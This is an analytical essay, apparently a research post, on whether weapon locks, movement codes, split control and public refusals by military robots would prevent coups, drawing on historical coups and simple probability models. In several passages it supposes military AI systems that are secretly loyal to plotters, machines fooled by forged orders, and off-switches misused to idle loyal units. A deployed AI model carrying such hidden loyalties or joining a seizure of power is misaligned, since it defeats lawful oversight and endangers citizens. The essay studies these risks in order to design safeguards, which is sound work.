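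The ammunition shortage in Tripoli was therefore hidden, and an officer who saw armored cars in the street had no reason to suspect it. The case shows that a bluff can work, but it is weak evidence about a lock that everyone has heard of. The plotters may also have needed few shots. Many officers were tired of the monarchy, and some belonged to a separate conspiracy. Its leaders had refused to help Qaddafi but had not told their followers, who joined in. In the southern province of Fezzan, the plotters did not even disarm the security force.

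The 1975 coup in Dhaka is closer to a case of occupation working without a threat to shoot. The plotters' tanks had no shells, and the army did not attack even after the tanks' commander admitted this. But the plotters also had soldiers with working guns. Other plotters may have been short of ammunition too, but lists of coups such as Powell and Thyne's don't record it.

### Tanks that people stopped fearing

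The plotters in Moscow in August 1991 had plenty of ammunition, but their troops were reluctant to use it. The plotters sent about 350 tanks into the city. Boris Yeltsin climbed onto one and addressed the crowd, and the state evening news unexpectedly showed the scene. Viewers could see that the tank's crew had let him, and could assume that officers all over the country had seen it too.

The comparison is imperfect because the tanks could have fired, and nobody could be sure that other crews would be as tolerant. It still supports the objection. A tank that people no longer fear may be worse for plotters than no tank, because it shows everyone that the plotters cannot back their orders with force.

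### The ten-unit example with a known lock

In the earlier ten-unit example, the plotters hold two units, and each uncommitted commander joins them if he thinks their chance of winning is above 0.55. Now suppose the plotters' units are machines. The beliefs in this table are invented.

| What the commanders have heard | Plotters' chance of winning | Value of joining | Value of staying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
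| Machines hold the key places in the capital | 0.7 | −30 | −60 | All eight join |
| The machines' weapons are locked | 0.5 | −50 | −40 | All eight stay |
| One armed human company is with the machines | 0.6 | −40 | −50 | All eight join |

Here the lock defeats the coup even though the plotters had not planned to fire any shots. An armed company much smaller than any of the ten units is then enough to make the coup succeed.

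Both results depend on how far news of the lock lowers the commanders' estimate. If it had fallen only to 0.6, the plotters would have won without the company, and if it had fallen to 0.4, the company's extra 0.1 would not have been enough. Nobody has measured how much such news would influence real officers.

### Whether officers would believe in the lock

Defenders of the original argument can reply that officers might not trust the lock. The plotters may have found a way around it, or an engineer may have given them the code. If the president holds the code and the plotters have captured him, they may have forced him to reveal it.

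Suppose a commander will join the plotters if he thinks their chance of success is at least 0.55. He puts it at 0.5 if the lock works and 0.7 if they have defeated it. If *q* is his confidence that the lock works, his overall estimate is 0.7 − 0.2*q*, which falls below 0.55 only when *q* is above 0.75. A commander who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the machines can fire will therefore join, even though he believes the lock probably works.

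A commander who has personally watched engineers test the lock may still join a coup if he thinks his colleagues expect the machines to fire. The lock therefore has its full effect only if it is common knowledge. A government that first mentions it during a coup will sound desperate, so it would do better to demonstrate the lock publicly in peacetime, with officers from many units present.

This reply is strong against a secret or untested lock but weaker against one that officers have used for years, because they would know from training exercises that the machines do nothing without a code. Their confidence in the lock could disappear quickly, though, since a single shot from one of the plotters' machines would show everyone that it had failed.

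### Blocking and detaining without firing

Machines can also obstruct people who are not afraid of them. A heavy vehicle parked across a road stops traffic whether or not its gun works. Suppose a dozen vehicles with locked guns stand between a loyal garrison and the palace, and the garrison needs ten minutes to clear each one. The delay is two hours, about as long as the takeover in Benghazi lasted, according to ADST.

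A lock also leaves the machines with some power to frighten people, because a ten-ton vehicle can injure someone by driving into them even when its gun is disabled.

But locked machines are easier to attack than soldiers. Officers told Singh that they did not want to fight their own army or sacrifice their men. If a robot that cannot shoot were blocking a gate, a loyal captain could have his troops push it aside or blow it up without killing a comrade or losing a soldier. Unarmed soldiers might hold the gate longer, because he would have to hurt them to clear it.

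If plotters cannot shoot, anyone can challenge them at little risk. The loyal officers who arrested the plotters in Ghana in 1967 took a serious risk, but a lock on lethal force would make a similar challenge much safer. If the first challenge succeeded, others would probably follow.

Machines are also weaker evidence of support than soldiers are. A hundred soldiers outside a ministry all agreed to come, or at least did not refuse, while one officer could have sent a hundred machines. Another officer deciding which side to join can tell that somebody controls the machines, but not much about how many people support the coup. This is true even if the machines can fire, but it matters more when a lock prevents them from firing, because the plotters then need human support to win.

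The reply therefore works best where an occupation matters as an obstacle, as Luttwak emphasized, and less well where it matters as a signal, as in Singh's account, because a known lock takes away much of the signal's value. Detention falls in between, because a machine can block a door, but a prisoner who knows that it can't shoot has less reason to stay quiet or sign a resignation.

### Armed people beside the machines

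Plotters could make up for the lock by sending some armed people with the machines. In the seizure of Gurnada, a small group of Ahmed's men with only hand weapons immobilized a force that had tanks. Being in the right place helped them, but they also had an accomplice inside, so their success was partly due to surprise and tribal loyalty.

The armed company in the example helps the plotters only if other commanders know about it. Suppose that commanders who hear about it put the plotters' chance of winning at 0.6, while the others stay at 0.5. If four of the eight hear about it, those four join, and the plotters reach the six units they need. If only three hear, the plotters have five units and lose. Locked machines spread around a capital would gain credibility from the company only if officers thought it could reach the machines in time.

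A lock might even make a few armed people more powerful. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that plotters could succeed with 10 percent of the military's AI systems secretly loyal to them, as long as the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Locks could cause that inaction. If most of an army's firepower were in machines and nobody issued the code to unlock them, a company with rifles might be among the few forces in the capital able to shoot.

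This is probably the best reply for the near future, because every army still has plenty of soldiers with ordinary guns. But the plotters then have to persuade some of those soldiers, which the machines were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Fear of punishment afterward

Officers may worry less about being shot during the coup than about what the winner will do to them later. *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews 2024) cites research showing that dictators purge military elites after coups. Purges are also known to follow failed coups, according to *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize*. An officer who backs the loser can therefore expect trouble whether the coup succeeds or fails, and a lock on the machines won't protect him from court-martial or dismissal.

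Qaddafi describes one of his fellow plotters, Omar Meheishy, in this position. Meheishy demanded a signed note with the date of the coup before he would rejoin his battalion. Qaddafi writes that when Meheishy did travel, he hid outside the camp in civilian clothes and went in only after the coup had visibly begun. Meheishy apparently feared being caught in a coup that had failed or never started, since he had no reason to fear his friends' guns. Qaddafi may have exaggerated the story, because the two men later fell out.

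Suppose that in the ten-unit example, a commander who backs the government also expects to lose *f* from the plotters' gunfire, whoever wins in the end. His threshold for joining the coup becomes 0.55 − *f*/200. If *f* is 10, a tenth of the penalty for backing the loser, the threshold falls to 0.50. A lock that removes this danger would raise it only slightly, back to 0.55.

But the reply doesn't answer the objection. The payoffs in the table above already leave out fear of being shot, and the plotters still lose when there is a lock. Commanders who care only about eventual punishment want to know who will win, and they have good reason to think a side is less likely to win if its machines cannot fight. Baker and colleagues' model separates how feasible an overthrow is from how desirable it is, and a lock would mostly affect feasibility.

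Capozza reports that coups succeed most often for the actors with the least firepower. He argues that plotters choose their moment. If so, those with few weapons may succeed more often because they wait until they have arranged enough support, not because firepower matters little. Plotters with locked machines might also wait, so a lock could prevent coups if a good enough opportunity never comes.

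### When the plotter lawfully holds the codes

The objection fails if the person seizing power can unlock the machines. If South Korea's President Yoon had sent locked machines to the National Assembly in December 2024 and held the codes himself, everyone at the gate would have known that the machines might fire.

A lock that everyone knows about could even help such a president. Suppose he controls two of the ten units, and four of the other eight consist of machines. Without a lock, all eight might fight him. If he alone can unlock the machines, at most four can fight him, and every commander can work this out before choosing a side. The president can also unlock the weapons of the units he trusts and leave the rest locked.

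A president also has less convincing to do than a rebellious colonel, because officers already assume he is in charge. Plotters from outside the government have to persuade them that power has changed hands. Davidson points out that self-coups are often gradual. A leader fills the courts and the legislature with supporters and changes the law step by step. Most of these steps require no weapons, so locks on weapons would not prevent them, and there may be no single announcement for officers to disbelieve.

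Davidson also thinks it might be legal, under current American law, to program military robots to follow the head of state's instructions. A lock whose codes the president controls would not replace human soldiers' reluctance to break the law.

The objection applies again if an official whom the president cannot command holds the codes. If that official publicly refused to release them, everyone would know that the president's machines could not fire, much as the capture or defection of a general would show everyone that a plot was in trouble. The official would have to announce the refusal quickly, and commanders would have to believe that the president had no other way to unlock the weapons.

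### How much of the argument survives

A weapon lock directly prevents machines only from releasing weapons, but it can also change what the officers watching them expect. Coups often depend on those expectations, so the original argument is too strong if it means that a lock leaves positioning and signaling as useful to plotters as before.

The objection is strongest when an army consists mostly of machines, the plotters lack the codes and have few armed followers, and officers have long known that the lock works. No coup so far has met these conditions. In today's armies, plotters could usually find some soldiers with rifles, so a lock on a few robots would not make a position look undefended.

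Even where the objection holds, locked machines can still delay a relief force, watch a garrison or carry the plotters' troops. How much this helps the plotters depends on how quickly someone challenges the machines. If loyal units wait for instructions, an obstacle they could have cleared in two hours may stay in place until the government has fallen.

Researchers could use a war game to test how locking the weapons affects officers' expectations. They could show officers the same machines outside a ministry, telling some that the weapons were locked, others that they were not, and the rest nothing. Each officer would then estimate the plotters' chance of winning and guess the other officers' estimates. Nobody in a game risks prison or death, so researchers would learn more about what the officers expect than about what they would dare to do.

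## Safeguards on movement, detention and standing aside

Machines with locked weapons can hold a roadblock for as long as nobody challenges them, so the outcome depends heavily on what the rest of the army does. In many coups it does very little. Mali's National Guard in 2020 and most of the Bangladeshi army in 1975 stood aside while small forces took over. Nobody seems to have counted how many units join, resist or stand aside in coups.

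Plotters sometimes rely on others standing aside. In June 2023 the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent his Wagner Group toward Moscow. According to Forking Paths' *Why the Russian Coup Plot Failed*, the convoy captured Rostov-on-Don and met limited resistance. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) thinks Prigozhin was counting on a group of senior officers to stay neutral or support him silently. He called off the march for reasons that remain unclear, and he had denied wanting to topple President Vladimir Putin. The case shows how far an armed column can get when others stand aside, but not that this one would have won.

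### Why inaction helps whoever moves first

The ten-unit example gave each uncommitted commander only two choices, and either could ruin him. Suppose he can also keep his troops in barracks, which leaves him 20 worse off whoever wins, because both sides will think less of him. With the earlier payoffs, he backs the government if he puts the plotters' chance of winning below 0.3, joins the plotters if he puts it above 0.8, and stands aside in between. If the plotters raise his estimate from 0.2 to 0.4, the government loses his support even though he does not join the plot.

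Inaction could matter even more with machines. On the AXRP podcast, Filan suggested that a coup would be harder if an army's AI systems were as diverse as people are. Davidson replied with the case of a plotter who secretly controls 10 percent of the systems while the rest do nothing.

Suppose a plotter controls one of ten machine units, and the side with more active units wins. The earlier rule that plotters need six units applies only if all the others back the government. If the other nine do nothing, the plotter wins with his one unit, though two resisting units would beat him. If nine human commanders each had an independent 20 percent chance of resisting, at least two would resist 56 percent of the time. Nine machine units running the same software would probably all resist or all do nothing.

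Designers might well make machines default to inaction when orders conflict or the chain of command is unclear, because a machine that does nothing cannot shoot the wrong people. Plotters can trigger this default by arresting a minister. Training machines to refuse illegal orders, as Forethought recommends, does not solve the problem, because the plotter would still win even if the nine idle units refused every order he gave them.

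Forethought also raises a more speculative rule, under which autonomous weapons could never fire on a country's own citizens. The army could use them abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and other AI systems, but only human soldiers would deal with an insurrection by people. This rule would protect crowds, but it would also stop the machines from firing on human plotters attacking the government.

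### Machines that resist

A machine that resists a coup has to decide which side is lawful, and both sides usually claim to be. Forethought considers three ways to settle unclear cases and sees a danger in each. If machines followed the intentions of the people who wrote their rules, those intentions could include some that nobody else could find in the text. If machines deferred to a committee, such as a supreme court, the committee could stage a coup. If machines interpreted the rules themselves, they might act on a loophole. Forethought thinks it is more promising to have machines predict what a committee would decide in good faith, though this is harder to define. Its firmest advice is to test the machines beforehand on as many strange cases as possible.

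Plotters could also give the machines false information, such as a forged order or a report that the president has died. The machines might then identify the loyalists as the lawbreakers and fight for the plotters.

Honest mistakes could also start a fight, because coup attempts are rare. In the study of mechanized armies described earlier, about 2.5 percent of country-years had one. Suppose 25 of 1,000 country-years have a coup attempt, and each of the other 975 has one harmless event that resembles a coup, such as an unannounced exercise. Machines that recognized 95 percent of the attempts and misread 5 percent of the harmless events would intervene correctly about 24 times and wrongly about 49 times.

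Davidson doubts that designers can stay neutral. Once a state has automated its military, he told AXRP, it has settled what the machines will do in a constitutional crisis, even if nobody thought about it. He gives the example of California trying to leave the United States illegally but with broad public support. The machines would help California if they did nothing and the federal government if they enforced the law.

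Designers could reduce the harm from mistakes by allowing machines to resist only in ways people can undo. If a machine misjudges the situation and parks across the road to the palace, someone can move it an hour later.

### Authorization to move and detain

Governments' rules so far mostly concern lethal force. A broader control could require a code from outside before machines left their base or detained anyone. This would stop the column of vehicles with locked weapons that drives to the palace in the original argument.

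A lock on movement would also change what officers infer from a column in the street. The presence of machines that can move freely is weak evidence that a coup has wider support, but if the machines need a code to move, either the officials who hold the codes have approved or someone has defeated the lock. The lock would make it harder for plotters to get the machines out, but any that appeared would be more convincing evidence of support.

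The February 1966 coup in Ghana shows how much a lock on movement would depend on who holds the codes. *How to Prevent Coups* (De Bruin 2020) describes how Colonel Emmanuel Kotoka began moving troops from Kumasi toward Accra. President Kwame Nkrumah was on a trip to Vietnam, and the chief of defense staff and other top officers were in Addis Ababa. If Kotoka had commanded machines that could not leave Kumasi without a code, he would have needed help from whoever held the codes in Nkrumah's absence. But machines under loyal officers would have needed codes too, and the people most likely to issue them were abroad.

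A lock on movement can therefore cause the inaction that helps plotters, especially if they have soldiers and ordinary trucks. A government could give a few units standing permission to reach the palace in an emergency, but plotters would then most want to recruit those units.

A machine that detains people could be built to release a prisoner after a fixed time unless a judge confirmed the arrest. Officers who knew about this rule would have a reason to wait before giving up on a captured president, since he might soon be free. The time limit would have to be short, because President Keita of Mali resigned within hours of his arrest. Plotters could still get around the rule by posting a few soldiers at the door.

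### Splitting control of the machines

Forethought recommends that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup. It is hard to say how much is enough, because that depends on what the other units do. In the example above, one unit in ten is enough if the other nine stay idle, but far too little if two of them resist.

Forethought suggests putting junior officers in charge of small groups of machines, so that a general can assemble a large force only through his subordinates. This would restore the coordination game that automation could remove. Each subordinate could refuse, but he would also try to guess what the others would do, and a convincing broadcast might still persuade him to go along.

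Another possibility is to let a large group of machines act together only on orders that several people have approved. Major changes of objective could require more approvals, and a court could veto unlawful orders. Suppose an order needs approval from three of five officials. If each official has an independent 20 percent chance of supporting a plotter, the plotter will get at least three approvals about 6 percent of the time.

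Loyalists would also need approval from three of the five officials. If each official independently has a 60 percent chance of approving resistance in the confused first hours, loyalists will get the three approvals about 68 percent of the time. If the plotters have already detained two officials, all three of the others must approve, and the chance falls to about 22 percent. A government could require fewer approvals for defensive orders, but plotters would then describe their own orders as defensive.

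Davidson also suggests putting AI systems from two companies on each robot, so that one controls it and the other can shut it down. A secret loyalty in one system would then not be enough to make the robot join a coup, but it might be enough to switch the robot off. A plotter who could switch off nine units would need only one of his own. Forethought's proposed remote off-switch under human control carries the same risk if one person can use it on the whole army.

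### Evidence from rival armed forces

Rulers have long split control of their soldiers through counterbalancing. De Bruin used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to record the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, she adds that a counterbalancing force needs access to the places plotters attack.

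In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) closely studied 16 coup attempts, 12 failed and four successful, to find out why counterweights make coups less likely to succeed. She concluded that soldiers' incentive to resist matters more than any difficulty plotters have in coordinating across separate forces, whose leaders rarely meet.

This makes it difficult to get the same protection by dividing up machines. Separate commands would make coordinating a coup harder, but robots don't fear losing their jobs, so the will to resist would have to come from the people who run each force or from software that judges who is lawful.

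Counterweights can also provoke coups. Before the 1966 coup, Nkrumah had tried to expand his presidential guard and create a militia, and army officers feared that he planned to abolish the army. After the coup, Police Commissioner John Harlley complained that this "private army" cost more than half a million pounds a year. Officers might have even more reason to fear a president who was building a separate force of robots, because robots could replace them.

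According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin found that the risk of a coup attempt rises in the year after a ruler creates a new counterweight. When she separated the forces by type, she found a higher risk after new militias and intelligence services, but no detectable increase after new militarized police forces or presidential guards. She could not rule out that rulers create counterweights because they already expect a coup.

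*Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (Kyzym 2025) gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. It compared changes in counterbalancing after failed coups with changes in autocracies that had not had one, and found that dictators counterbalance moderately more after a coup fails. If countries that have had one attempt are also likely to have another, new attempts would tend to follow new counterweights even if the counterweights caused none of them.

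Kyzym argues that building a rival force risks retaliation from the army, so dictators do it when the timing favors them. A government might likewise find it easiest to put safeguards on its machines just after defeating a coup, but that would also be a good time for a ruler to put the machines under his personal control. Escribà-Folch, Böhmelt and Pilster (2020) argue that counterbalancing is more strongly associated with personalist dictators, who rule through personal ties and weak institutions, than with other autocrats. Having several forces offers little protection against a self-coup if they all answer to the president. De Bruin's research does not cover self-coups.

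The figures in Matthews's study imply that a presidential guard lowers plotters' chance of success from about 58 percent to 42 percent. If the yearly chance of an attempt is 2.5 percent with or without the guard, the government's yearly chance of falling drops from 1.45 percent to 1.05 percent. By this rough calculation, a new force with the same effect would do more harm than good in any year when it provoked plotters enough to raise the chance of an attempt above about 3.5 percent.

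Researchers disagree about the overall benefit of counterbalancing. In his doctoral dissertation, Jonathan Powell found that coup-proofing, a broader set of measures that includes counterbalancing, prevents coups. Jerg Gutmann of the University of Hamburg, in a review of De Bruin's book, wrote that his own research had left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He wanted to see how her results for coup success would change if counterbalancing were measured in other ways.

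The risk that a counterweight turns a coup attempt into a civil war could be greater with robots, because robots under rival commanders would not share officers' reluctance to fight their own army. A force outside the army can also turn on the ruler. FIIA's *Pro-war reactions to PMC Wagner before and after Its mutiny* describes Wagner as an unofficial body meant to advance the regime's policies that ended up threatening the regime.

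### Refusals that everyone can see

Plotters benefit when nobody knows who has refused to join them. Forethought proposes "AI whistleblowing", in which AI systems alert independent people or organizations if someone asks for help with a coup. A private alert might lead to an arrest, but it would not show every garrison that the plotters' claim of full support was false, as a public refusal could.

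Suppose an officer thinks a plot is equally likely to have wide support or very little. Each unit has a 10 percent chance of refusing the plotters' orders if support is wide, and a 60 percent chance if there is very little. The plotters have given orders to three units.

| What the officer learns | His estimate that support is wide |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because refusals are secret | 50% |
| All three refusals would be public, and he hears of none | 92% |
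| One unit has publicly refused | 46% |
| Two units have publicly refused | 6% |

Two refusals leave the plotters' claim with almost no credibility. But once officers expect refusals to be announced, they will take silence as agreement, so plotters who can jam the announcements may be better off than if refusals had been secret. Engineers could instead have each unit regularly broadcast that it is under normal command. Jamming would then raise an alarm, but a broken transmitter would raise a false one.

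The table assumes that units refuse independently. Fifty robots running the same software would refuse together, so their refusal would reveal little about how many people opposed the plot, though it would still show that the plotters could not use those robots. Officers would also need a way to recognize forged refusals, and they could practice using it in peacetime.

A machine needs less judgment to refuse publicly than to resist. If it refuses by mistake, it fails to carry out a lawful order but doesn't attack anyone. Public refusal also leaves the decision to resist to people, who may include civilians, and shows them that the plotters have less support than they claim. ICNC's *Civil Resistance Against Coups* (2017) reports that civil society has challenged coups through mass nonviolent action and noncooperation dozens of times in recent decades. Public refusals would be less useful if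 everyone waited for someone else to act on them.

### Costs for ordinary military use

Armies move machines far more often than they use nuclear weapons. Ukraine's ground robots completed about 1,000 missions a day in October 2026. At one minute each, approving those missions would take one official nearly 17 hours a day. An enemy could also paralyze the machines by killing the officials or jamming their codes. Public refusals would show the enemy which units were not following orders.

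Splitting control also has drawbacks. De Bruin cites work by Caitlin Talmadge, Sheena Chestnut Greitens and others showing that coup-proofing can weaken armies in battle and give security forces incentives to repress civilians. Powell found that authoritarian leaders were more likely to face an insurgency when they had coup-proofed extensively and the risk of a coup was high. He argued that coup-proofing makes it harder for a state to mobilize against rebels, and that leaders who greatly fear a coup may tolerate an insurgency.

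A government could avoid many of these drawbacks by applying the restrictions only at home and in peacetime. It would then have to decide who can declare that peacetime has ended. If the president could do so alone, he or she could declare a false emergency to lift the restrictions and use the machines in a self-coup. Requiring the legislature's consent would make that harder, but it could delay the army's response to a real invasion.
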